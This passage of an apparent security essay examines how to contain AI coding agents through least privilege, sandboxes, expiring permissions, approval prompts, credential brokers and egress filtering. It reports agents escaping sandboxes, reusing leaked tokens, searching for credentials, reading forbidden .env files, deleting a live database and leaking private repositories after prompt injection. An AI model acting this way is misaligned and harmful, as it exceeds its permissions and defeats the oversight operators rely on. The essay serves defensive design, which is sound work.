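| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
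|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra escaped a browser's sandbox and, separately, combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. AISI considers its results consistent with the rating.

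A company should therefore assume that an agent running one of the strongest models could find an unknown flaw in an ordinary internal service if it spent a day trying. It is much less clear how often a released agent would try. OpenAI treats unauthorized actions by a model as a separate risk from criminals using the model, and says it needs safeguards against both.

Malware authors may not be far behind. AISI found that recent models with freely downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but it cautions that the comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

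### Are the controls the same?

Several security writers think none of this changes what a defender should do. SANS Internet Storm Center saw only speed and autonomy as new in the Hugging Face attack, and it still recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that machines use. McKerchar thinks it matters surprisingly little whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

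*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Similarly, the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses exploited by criminals who use AI are new, in a statement quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). In the agency's view, AI mainly gives organizations that neglect basic security less room for error.

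OpenAI agrees that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever. It recommends several independent controls for each security goal, since no single control should be assumed to be fully robust. It also plans to have agents attack its own systems continuously, and advises other companies to do the same with theirs, because gaps often open by accident when several harmless-looking changes combine.

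OpenAI and the SANS article recommend nearly the same controls but differ over how far to trust each one. OpenAI has the better case. The SANS article relied partly on benchmarks in which the strongest models solved only 10 to 20% of exploitation tasks. In OpenAI's internal tests, models have now solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once. That figure pools many attempts by different models, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a persistent agent also gets many attempts.

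McKerchar's practical advice is sounder than his general claim. He recommends blocking whole attack techniques instead of rushing to patch individual flaws, because the same control then applies to both known and unknown flaws. In the arithmetic above, such a control makes hundreds of attempts fail for the same reason, as does removing a permission. Controls that recognize a particular attacker, or only stop most attempts, lose much more of their value when the adversary is an agent.

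Some measures are also specific to agents. A post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack, co-written by a SANS author for heads of security, recommends tuning detection to bursts of parallel activity, naming a person responsible for each agent, and deciding in advance who may shut one down. Shutting down an agent requires permission that removing a worm does not, because it also stops work that someone assigned.

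## Does least privilege limit an agent as it limits malware?

Least privilege gives a program only the access its job requires. It has a better chance than most defenses of working on an agent, because a program can't misuse access it doesn't have. Choosing which access to withhold is the hard part, because developers often don't know what access a task will require when they start it.

### Protection that ignores motives

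In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protecting shared computers, including least privilege. They wrote that least privilege mainly limits the damage from "an accident or error", which fits an overstepping agent better than it fits a worm.

Another of their principles is to refuse access unless a rule explicitly grants it. If such a rule is missing, someone's work stops, so people notice the mistake quickly. A gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed because ordinary work never exposes it. Hegelich and colleagues point out that coding agents, which inherit their user's access, usually start from the opposite default.

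Two years before that paper, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone could run an untrusted program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. He wanted a method that would work on "an arbitrary program", so it couldn't depend on reading the code or guessing what the owner was after. He described confinement as a constraint that someone imposes on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program. He accepted that some programs that work unconfined would fail under this constraint.

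Lampson's simplest rule forbids a confined program from calling any other program, which he considers quite impractical. His replacement rule allows calls only to programs that are trustworthy or also confined. OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 did not meet this rule, because the confined agents could call a package mirror that was neither trustworthy nor confined.

Confinement also does not prevent harm done through the work a program is allowed to do. Lampson notes that a service may not do what its owner advertised, and he saw no general technical remedy except certifying the program. A coding agent produces code that leaves the sandbox and runs elsewhere. An agent with its own aims could put a back door in a file it has permission to edit, and least privilege would not prevent this. Least privilege is more effective against an agent that oversteps, because such an agent usually does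 so by trying to access something outside its task.

Agents and malware differ in their motives and the form of their code, but least privilege depends on neither, so those differences don't matter under the transfer test. However, someone must be able to list the necessary access beforehand.

### A repair and a deployment

A package usually needs access to only a few things. A library that reads spreadsheets needs the spreadsheet and some memory. It doesn't need the developer's private keys, and next month's version won't either. Installing a package also requires a connection to the registry and a folder to write in, but those needs are much the same from one project to the next.

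The permissions an agent needs change with the task. Suppose an agent must fix a program that ignores a timeout setting because one file never passes the setting to another. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists the permissions for a similar task. The agent starts with the first source file, that file's tests and permission to run them. It may ask for the second source file when it gets that far. It may not read the packaging notes, change the project's list of dependencies or use the network.

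Now suppose the developer also wants the repaired program to go live. The permissions for this depend on the company, but they might look like those on the right:

| | Repairing the timeout | Deploying the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Edit two source files and one test file | Read the finished build |
| Commands | Run the relevant tests | Start the release process |
| Network | None | The build server and the cloud provider |
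| Credentials | None | One that can replace this program's live version |
| Likely cost of a mistake | A damaged working copy, which the developer can restore | An outage for customers |

The two lists have almost nothing in common. If the developer asks for both jobs in one session, and the operator must set all permissions before it starts, the agent needs everything on both lists. It may spend an hour editing code while holding a production credential that it needs for one minute. Over a normal week, the same agent might also update a database, read error logs and install a new library. An operator who doesn't want to write a new list for each job will probably give the agent the developer's full access.

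Even the short list of permissions for the repair can allow more than it appears to. Goel says build pipelines amplify an agent's privileges, because a pipeline that the agent triggers may hold production credentials that the agent lacks. If submitting a change automatically starts a deployment, an agent that is allowed to submit changes can also deploy them. Lampson's rule about calls applies here too. The pipeline must either run the agent's changes without production credentials or wait for a person to approve the release. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the second arrangement in general terms, comparing it to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys.

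Strict permissions also have a side effect on agents that they don't have on malware. Jha and colleagues found that refusing an agent a permission can lead it to take unsafe actions. Most of the documented incidents followed an obstacle, and each permission that an operator withholds can become one. Limiting permissions is still useful, since the PocketOS database would have survived if the token had covered only web domains. But the refusal has to come from something that the agent can't change, and the agent needs a permitted way to request more access.

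### What a sandbox shares with the computer around it

The usual way to enforce such limits on a developer's machine is a sandbox. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and network connections. A program requests this access by making a system call to the kernel.

In the lightest sandboxes, the agent's commands run directly on the machine, and the kernel blocks system calls that break a set of rules. Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS work this way. A container goes further and gives programs their own view of the files, processes and network, although they still use the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It depends on a monitor, a program on the host that supplies its virtual hardware.

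The startup times below come from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, who built the fastest of the three:

| Type | What it shares with the host | What a flaw could expose | Startup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel rules (Sandlock) | The kernel and any permitted files | The whole machine, if the flaw is in the kernel | About 6 ms |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The kernel and any shared folders | The whole machine, if the flaw is in the kernel | About 300 ms |
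| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The monitor and any shared folders | Only the virtual machine, unless the flaw is in the monitor | About 100 ms |

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) argues for microVMs because an agent that takes over the small kernel inside still has to get through the monitor. Amazon runs its cloud customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. Prasakis treats containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open how microVMs compare with rules such as Seatbelt's. That comparison depends on the attack. Wang and Zheng assume that the host's kernel has no exploitable flaws, and recommend a microVM when hostile programs from different customers share a computer.

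A developer running an ordinary coding agent may not need that much protection. With the strongest models, it is harder to assume that the kernel is secure, since OpenAI's agents took over the mirror's machine through a Linux flaw. This is a reason for OpenAI's new rule that risky code must run in virtual machines.

All three types normally share the project folder because the agent works there, so a sandbox does little to protect the project itself. In SideKernel, an agent can read, change or destroy anything in the folder where the user starts it, which Prasakis lists as an accepted risk. Files that the agent writes there can also run later with the developer's full access, like the settings files that the Tensorlake worm leaves behind.

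### How eleven coding agents enforce their limits

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. Codex and Gemini CLI have built-in sandboxes that rely on the operating system, and Claude Code offers one as an option. The other eight depend mostly on rules inside the harness, on asking the user, or on the user to provide isolation.

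Some of those rules are elaborate. Hermes, an open-source agent, refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, such as erasing a disk, even if the user has switched off approvals. OpenCode parses each shell command instead of just searching its text, but by default it allows nearly everything inside the project. OpenHands asks the model to rate the risk of its own actions, combines this with other checks and acts on the worst rating. Using the worst rating is sensible because a model that sees nothing wrong with an action will probably rate it as safe. At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, has little more than limits on cost, time and number of steps.

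Product size doesn't explain these differences. Hermes is among the largest of the eleven and has no operating-system isolation of its own, though it can run commands in separate environments that provide some. Barbaste and colleagues call sandboxing a choice that takes substantial work, since each built-in version requires thousands of lines of code.

Pi, another open-source agent, deliberately omits a sandbox. Its developers argue that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and they let users add outside isolation as an extension. They are right about checks that run inside the harness, which an agent may be able to avoid by using a different tool. Their argument is much weaker against limits that the kernel enforces on every command, which are also the limits users are least likely to set up on their own.

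### Two sandboxes built for coding agents

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock is a Linux tool for confining the individual commands that an agent runs. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so starting a container for each one adds a noticeable delay, and developers often can't use administrator rights to set up heavier forms of confinement. In Sandlock, the kernel enforces every rule that can be settled in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A separate supervisor program handles decisions that depend on what the command does while running.

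The supervisor partly solves the problem of unpredictable needs. Installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't. A fixed list has to allow the network for both. With Sandlock, the harness can detect when the tests start and withdraw network access without restarting anything. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a command's name as a barrier, because a program can rename a tool or imitate it. The supervisor uses the name only to decide when to tighten the rules that the kernel enforces. Sandlock can also hold back changes to files until the user has previewed them.

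Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. A database ran at normal speed inside it, although each small network message took about 35 microseconds longer when the supervisor had to check its destination. In ten tests, Sandlock blocked everything it was supposed to block, including forbidden files, an unlisted host and excessive memory use, and allowed the rest. These tests confirm that the rules take effect, but they provide little evidence about whether Sandlock would contain an agent that spends hours looking for a way out.

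SideKernel, which Prasakis built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary and assumes it has full control inside the virtual machine, whether through an attacker's instructions or the model's own mistakes. Claude's login credentials normally stay outside the virtual machine. Most of the design effort went into making the sandbox pleasant to use, with automatic access to the current folder and a clipboard that works between the Mac and the virtual machine.

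Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests of convenience features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free product from the container company Docker, each passed 19, and the others passed 12. Because the tests didn't measure security, a high score doesn't mean a product is more secure. Prasakis chose the tests and ran them alone, and acknowledges that this may have biased the results. SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review, and the paper gives no figures for its effect on speed.

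### Permissions that expire

Sandlock can withdraw one permission when the work moves to a new stage. Santos-Grueiro applies this idea to every temporary permission an agent gets. He calls access "lingering authority" if the agent still has it after the part of the task that justified it is over. In the timeout example, the agent needs the second source file only until the tests pass.

His system, PORTICO, is a program between the model and its tools. Before the task, someone writes a contract that states what the agent has at the start, what it may request, what is always forbidden and what ends each temporary permission. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and purpose. PORTICO itself runs the tests and cancels the handle once they pass. The agent may still remember the file's name,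 but it can no longer open the file. The model can't change its permissions by saying that it needs a file or has finished with one. This would be especially important for an agent with its own aims, which could make up a good reason.

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder, an open model. One set of 17 scenarios put forbidden files and actions within the agent's reach. Another set had 37 coding tasks, many of which required access beyond the initial permissions:

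| Permissions | Rate of forbidden actions, first set | Tasks completed, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed list of allowed tools and paths | 82% | 97% |
| General-purpose sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, initial permissions only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% |

A working monitor would score zero almost automatically, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scoring counted as forbidden. The completion rates are more informative because they show that narrow permissions alone made the agent nearly useless for this kind of work, while temporary permissions restored most of the lost completions.

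To isolate the effect of expiry, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The agent completed all ten runs with either version. When it then tried to use an expired permission, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. But expiry can keep the agent from finishing its task if it comes too early. In another 42 tests on real projects, the agent finished 31 with expiring permissions and all 42 without expiry. Some contracts had ended a permission while the agent still needed it, or gave no way to renew it.

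Saltzer and Schroeder had already described this dilemma for human users. Withdrawing access immediately can disrupt someone's work, but letting them finish may be unacceptable if the data is sensitive. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write. For a company whose agents do hundreds of different tasks a week, writing them could easily be a bigger burden than the lost completions. Contracts would make the most sense for recurring jobs, such as updating dependencies, and for rare but dangerous permissions, such as permission to deploy.

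PORTICO also checks only actions that pass through it, and it has to determine what each shell command will do before allowing it. Commands it can't classify either fail or need a person's approval. It still needs a sandbox underneath, in case a command does something its text doesn't reveal.

Permissions that expire seem to be rare in both research and products. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that run for long periods, finds many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them lapse. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that a user's approval can carry over into later tasks and sessions, where it may permit something the user never considered. Saltzer and Schroeder advised being skeptical of any system that saves time by remembering an earlier permission check.

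### Do approval prompts work?

Most coding agents handle unforeseen needs by asking the user. An approval prompt is a form of least privilege in which the user grants one action at a time, without having to list the allowed actions in advance. In principle this suits agents well, because the user knows what the task is for. But the user has to read each request, and Goel warns of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many similar requests.

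The clearest published figure is from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Fatigue may explain this, but a careful user would also accept most requests, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. Somebody who refuses 70 requests out of 1,000 might have refused every dangerous one or none of them. The share of dangerous requests that users accept would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published it.

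Developers have responded partly by making agents ask for approval less often. Gemini CLI has four settings, from a read-only mode to one that approves everything, which is intended for automated scripts. When a user of OpenCode chooses "always allow" for a command that saves a change in git, OpenCode approves later commands of that kind but not other git commands. Such rules reduce the number of questions, but they bring back the problem of approvals that outlast their purpose.

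The other response is automatic review, in which a second model judges an action before it runs. According to Barbaste and colleagues, both Claude Code and Codex now apply fixed rules first and then a model, with the user or the operating system's sandbox as the last barrier. In Codex, the reviewer receives a condensed record of the session and the exact action. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, or answers in the wrong format, Codex refuses the action. Codex also limits the number of rejections per turn, which should make it harder for an agent to get an action approved by trying many variations. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after a certain number of refusals.

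An automated reviewer improves on a person who has stopped reading, but it can still allow attacks or refuse harmless operations. Hegelich and colleagues tested a small model as a judge on simulated attacks and ordinary programming work. It blocked every attack, but only because it refused nearly everything, including 98.3% of the harmless operations. Their own system of fixed rules refused none of the harmless operations and blocked 93.9% of the attacks before they adjusted it to the test. Because they were comparing their own system with a model small enough to run on a local machine, the result doesn't measure how well the reviewers in Claude Code or Codex work. But it shows that a reviewer's block rate means little without its rate of false refusals. Each false refusal also gives an agent another obstacle to try to get around.

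### How many people use a sandbox?

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of the agent users, 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox or other isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's professional contacts, startup founders and fellow students. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects isolation to be less common among agent users in general.

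Who counts as using a sandbox is also somewhat unclear. Seven of the 35 who had never used one said their agent's built-in sandboxing was enough. If all seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68, or 49%, were using some kind of isolation. But some may have wrongly assumed it was on, since most respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default.

The 33 current and former users most often complained about having to set up their tools and logins again and about getting network connections to work (eight people each). Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. These complaints support Saltzer and Schroeder's last principle, that protection must be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly.

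Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, however, 21 said they had never considered it, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Unlike a better clipboard, a sandbox that is on by default, like the one in local versions of Codex, will reach people who aren't looking for one.

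## Can secrets be kept from an agent that has to use them?

A sandbox can keep an agent away from credentials that its task doesn't require. But an agent that opens pull requests or deploys a website has to log in to a service, and the easiest way to allow that is to put a key where the agent can read it. *Agent Authenticator* calls such keys the worst kind of credential, because they permit too much and anyone who copies one can use it.

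Developers can remove keys from the agent's environment, block it from reading the places where keys remain, issue short-lived tokens, or have a separate program log in on the agent's behalf. Only the last method keeps a key secret from an agent that needs to use it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent software still handles secrets without standard practices.

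### Cleaning up files and the environment

Many developers keep credentials in a .env file, which they load when they start a program. The contents become environment variables, named values that a program normally passes to every program it starts. A test the agent runs may therefore receive a production password it doesn't need. GitGuardian (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, that Wiz Research disclosed in June. A settings file in someone else's project could start a program without the developer's consent, and that program inherited the developer's live Amazon cloud credentials.

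Telling an agent not to read secrets is unreliable. eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) reports that Claude read a colleague's .env file although the project's instructions specifically told it not to. Whatever an agent reads goes to the company that runs the model, so the secrets left the machine.

Removing a credential works against both worms and agents, but someone first has to know it is there. An audit in *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes the security of a group of healthcare agents, found keys in shell startup files, in settings files that any user could read, and in .env files. PocketOS's token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task.

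A harness can also remove environment variables before it runs a command. Three widely used coding agents do this differently:

| Coding agent | What it can remove | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, and any others that match the user's patterns | On |
| Claude Code | Variables that the user lists | Off |
| Gemini CLI | Variables that look like secrets | Off |

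OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes the Codex filter, and Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) gives its default. According to Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit every token in the user's environment unless the user changes the settings. The Gemini CLI settings list hosted by Mintlify shows the filter as off, but Mintlify's *environment variables* page describes it as automatic. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode asks the user before an agent reads a .env file.

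A variable's name is a poor guide to what it contains. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that Codex's filter misses some cloud providers' variables and the connection strings that programs use to reach a database. A connection string often includes a password, but its variable may have a name like DATABASE_URL. A scanner that checks values instead of names will recognize keys with a standard format, but it can miss passwords because they can be almost any text.

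The filter also removes tokens that the agent needs. Vaughan reports that tools relying on a GitHub token then fail with an authentication error that doesn't mention the filter. In the case from Anthropic's internal log, an authentication error led the agent to search for other tokens, so careless filtering could cause the kind of search it is meant to prevent.

Operators can start from an empty environment and add only the variables a job needs, so they don't have to guess from variable names which ones hold secrets. Codex supports this approach, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access unless a rule grants it.

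### Blocking reads of known places

Some credentials have to stay on the machine because other programs use them, but the operator can forbid the agent to read them. Vaughan's *Malware Now Hunts AI Coding Tools* recommends Codex rules that deny access to .env files, private keys and the folders where SSH and Amazon's tools keep credentials.

Malware also searches these places. A malicious release of the command-line tool for the password manager Bitwarden, available for 93 minutes in April 2026, searched well-known locations of this kind. But a harness's rules cover only what the harness starts, so they don't apply when the developer installs an infected package from an ordinary terminal.

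An agent may not need to check the well-known locations for secrets, because it can work out from what it reads where else they are kept. It might read a deployment guide, learn that the release password is in somebody's migration notes, and open the notes. No worm's list of locations would include that file, and most operators' rules wouldn't cover it either.

Even a rule that names the right file may not cover every tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, blocking a file in Claude Code's sandbox doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions for harnesses. One is to hide the places that store logins from every tool, a check that Joshi's own harness failed.

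#### A file that the compiler may read and the agent may not

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case that needed a more precise rule. Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files hold unpublished or licensed models, which Roy didn't want to send to an AI company. But the program can't be built without those files, and the agent has to build it to check its edits. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, therefore had to read files that the agent was not allowed to see.

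Claude Code had no way to express this rule. The agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same account. The permission rules match command text and file paths, and the sandbox matches paths, but neither can check which program is reading a file.

Roy listed fifteen ways a protected file's contents could reach the agent. The sandbox and the permission rules both covered two of them, the sandbox alone covered seven, and the permission rules alone covered one. Neither covered the other five, in which a program that the agent can legitimately trigger, such as the compiler or the version control system, reads the file. Roy inferred most of this classification from documentation, without a second rater. Roy had seen only two of the fifteen tried, and the permission rules refused both.

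The list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The last revision added no commands, but it extended the block on 15 existing ones to cover individual protected files as well as protected folders.

Over seven weeks of ordinary research, the rules refused 64 commands:

| Reason for the refusal | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Crossing a boundary on where the agent could work | 28 |
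| Using a destructive command, such as deletion | 26 |
| Deliberately probing a boundary | 5 |
| Trying to reach a protected file | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

In 54 cases, the offending command was part of a chain, and the harness blocked the whole chain. Many of these chains were harmless routines, such as deleting an old build before making a new one.

The record is good evidence that such rules interrupt normal work, but it can't show how often an agent goes after protected files. It covers only commands, so it leaves out refusals by the file-reading tool, and it would also miss any read that no rule covered. The count of four is a minimum because Roy used that category only when no earlier one fitted. Roy also warns that none of the counts can be used to estimate a rate.

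Credentials raise the same problem when a program the agent runs needs one. If the tests read a database password from a file, an agent that can edit and run the tests can't reliably be kept from the password. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps more widely in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. In 2,500 trials with six coding agents, a blocked operation was sometimes still reachable through an allowed tool or command.

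### Tokens that expire

Short-lived tokens help with forgotten copies, because a token that stops working soon after its job ends is useless to anyone who finds it later. Ordinary credentials last much longer. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026.

An operator can issue tokens per job by replacing the stored key with proof of identity, as npm's trusted publishing does. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a version based on SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program a signed identity document. The program can exchange this document for access to Vault, a secret store, so it doesn't need a permanent password to fetch its other passwords.

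PocketOS might have kept its database if the stray token had expired before the agent found it. But expiry offers little protection when a token is issued for the current job, because the agent can read it and use it for something else before it expires. Malware running at the time can do the same, as the TanStack worm did. When an agent oversteps, the token's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime.

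There is little research on keeping secrets from an agent that has to use them. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) includes only two papers in its category on how agents get limited, revocable credentials.

### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker adds the secret outside the sandbox, so the sandbox contains no copy for the agent to read. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends using one for outside services where possible. It warns that keeping a key in a secure store doesn't hide it from the agent if the store places it in the agent's environment. Anthropic's *secure deployment* guide describes the same arrangement for installations that need extra protection.

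Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how the broker in Docker Sandboxes works. Suppose an agent wants to open a pull request on GitHub:

1. Before the session, the developer saves a GitHub token in the computer's own password store, outside the sandbox.
2. Inside the sandbox, a meaningless placeholder takes the token's place.
3. The agent runs GitHub's command-line tool, which sends a request containing the placeholder.
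4. A proxy on the developer's computer intercepts the request and checks whether its destination is one that may receive the GitHub token.
5. If so, the proxy looks up the real token, writes it into the request in place of the placeholder and forwards the request to GitHub.
6. GitHub opens the pull request and replies. The agent gets the reply but never sees the token.

If the agent sends the placeholder to any other address, the recipient gets nothing of value. This check would have helped with a flaw in Claude Code that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed it. According to GitGuardian, a malicious project could redirect Claude Code's requests, including the user's API key, to an attacker's server. If a broker had added the key only to requests for Anthropic's own servers, the attacker would have received a placeholder.

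The private key for SSH connections, which developers use to reach servers and code repositories, also stays outside the sandbox. Programs inside can request a signature made with the key, but they can't read or copy it.

Roy considered a broker for the fluid simulation, a second account that would hold the protected files, build the program and return the result. But compiler error messages quote source code, so returning them can reveal parts of the protected files, while an agent that receives only "pass" or "fail" lacks the details it needs to fix its mistakes. Credentials are easier to protect than source code because the agent can use GitHub's reply without seeing the token.

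Docker's documentation notes, however, that some ways of logging in leave a real token inside the sandbox. A broker also can't easily hide a secret that a service sends in its reply, so an agent allowed to create access tokens could read the new ones. And the broker takes requests from the agent and has access that the agent lacks, as OpenAI's package mirror did, so a flaw in the broker could expose every key it holds.

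### Which methods stop a worm, and which stop an agent?

| Method | Worm with a fixed search list | Agent that searches by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Removing credentials | Can't find what the operator removed | Can't find it either, but is more likely to find what the operator missed |
| Blocking known places | Stopped there, if the rules apply to it | May find a copy elsewhere, or get another program to read the file |
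| Tokens issued per job | Can steal only tokens that still work, and has to use them quickly | Can use the current token for another purpose |
| Credential broker | Finds a placeholder | Finds a placeholder, but can still send requests |

Removing credentials and using a broker are the two methods that don't depend on how the adversary searches. Blocking access to known credential locations works much better against a worm than against an agent.

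Brokers also help more against worms than against misbehaving agents, because worm operators want to steal keys and use them later. An agent that oversteps is usually trying to make one request succeed, and it can do that through the broker without seeing the key. A worm inside the sandbox could also send requests through the broker, but only if its author had written it to do so, and only while it was running there.

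### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem, which Roy describes as a trusted program doing for an untrusted one what the untrusted one may not do itself. In Roy's study, the compiler could become a confused deputy by printing a protected file for the agent. A broker becomes one if it adds a key to a request that nobody should have made.

Suppose PocketOS had put its hosting token in a broker that added it to every request for Railway. The agent would never have seen the token, but its request to delete the volume would have worked just as well. (If the company had given the agent no access to Railway at all, even through the broker, the deletion would have failed.)

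GitHub had a real case of this kind in July 2026, involving a hijacked agent. As GitGuardian recounts, researchers at Noma Labs posted an issue in a public project that contained instructions for an agent run by GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents on code projects. The agent could also read the organization's private projects, and it fetched a file from one of them and published the contents in a comment. The researchers never obtained a credential, and the agent used only access it already had.

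Standard login checks don't prevent an agent from misusing its access. *AI Identity* notes that OAuth 2.1, a common standard for granting access, confirms that a token is valid and covers the type of request. An attacker can still get a correctly authenticated agent to use its access on the wrong target, and an overstepping agent can choose the wrong target by itself.

A broker therefore has to check requests as well as hold keys. The broker in *Caging the Agents* limits where the agent can send requests, how many it can send and how large they can be. These limits are easy to apply to any service, but a single small request to an approved address can still delete a database.

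Checking what a request would do is more effective. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic's proxy checks each git operation before attaching the real token, for example to make sure that the agent pushes only to the branch set for that session. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further and gives the agent a set of narrow actions instead of a general connection. The broker carries out each action itself, including commands on remote servers. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

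However, someone has to define those actions for every service and keep the definitions correct as the service changes. Docker's broker can work with almost any web service because it doesn't need to understand the requests. The extra work seems most worthwhile for credentials that can delete data, publish software or grant access to others. Checking the destination is probably enough for a token that can only read public documentation.

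Even if a broker can identify what every operation does, it can't observe why the agent requests it. Deleting a test volume may be part of one task and a serious mistake in another. Roy cites Byun and Li, who listed three ways for a system to learn the purpose of a request: ask whoever makes it, give each program a fixed purpose in advance, or infer the purpose. Asking the agent is unsafe even if it answers honestly. The PocketOS agent, for example, was trying to fix the test environment when it deleted the live database. A fixed purpose doesn't suit a program that does many different jobs, and Byun and Li thought purposes were hard to infer accurately.

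*Agent Authenticator* proposes getting the purpose from a person. The user signs a statement of what the agent may do and must separately approve sensitive actions, which they can do from another device. This brings back approval fatigue, but a broker that handles routine requests by rule would leave the user fewer questions to answer. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which gives each agent session its own set of permissions, points out that whatever checks an agent's calls must be able to reject them before they run, not just observe them.

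### Credentials that other people left in public

Secret isolation protects only the secrets that an operator controls. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with tokens from a public dataset, 14 of which still worked. Even a perfect broker for OpenAI's own keys would not have prevented this, because the tokens belonged to other people.

An agent looking for such credentials needs only one that fits its task. Many are publicly exposed, though not all would be useful. GitGuardian counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub projects in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also found 24,008 different secrets in public settings files for connecting AI models to outside tools, and verified that 2,117 worked.

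Coding agents may be increasing the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the code changes developers made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. It cautions against blaming the tool for the difference, since developers decide what to publish, and people who use Claude Code may work on different kinds of projects.

Whoever exposed a credential can revoke it, and should do so even if nobody seems to have used it. Deleting the file that contains it isn't enough, because copies may remain in the project's history or in someone's dataset. The owner often doesn't know about the leak, so the service that accepts the credential is better placed to act. It can search public sites for its own tokens and cancel them, make tokens expire quickly by default, and limit what each one permits.

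A service can also stop accepting credentials that work for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping a key inside a piece of hardware and requiring the agent's machine to prove that it has the hardware each time it logs in. There would then be no reusable token to leave in a dataset. The agent's operator can't make other companies adopt this. It can only limit which of their services the agent can contact.

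## Does filtering outbound traffic contain an agent?

A company can't revoke tokens that other people have left in public, but it can use egress filtering to block its agents from the services that accept them. Filtering also gives the company's own secrets some protection, because a thief gains nothing from a key that never leaves the machine. It works well against an adversary that needs an outside server, but a coding agent can do harm without one and may try every permitted service as a way out.

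### Checking where a request goes and what it carries

A strict filter allows connections only to destinations on a list. Blocking a list of forbidden destinations instead would be much weaker, since anyone can register a new web address in minutes.

Claude Code has an optional sandbox that limits network access to a list of permitted hosts. Anthropic explains that commands inside the sandbox can't reach the network directly. They can connect only to a proxy, a program running outside the sandbox on the same computer, which checks each host's name against the list. The list starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude submits the command with a list of the hosts it needs, and a second model reviews the two together. Its approval covers only that command.

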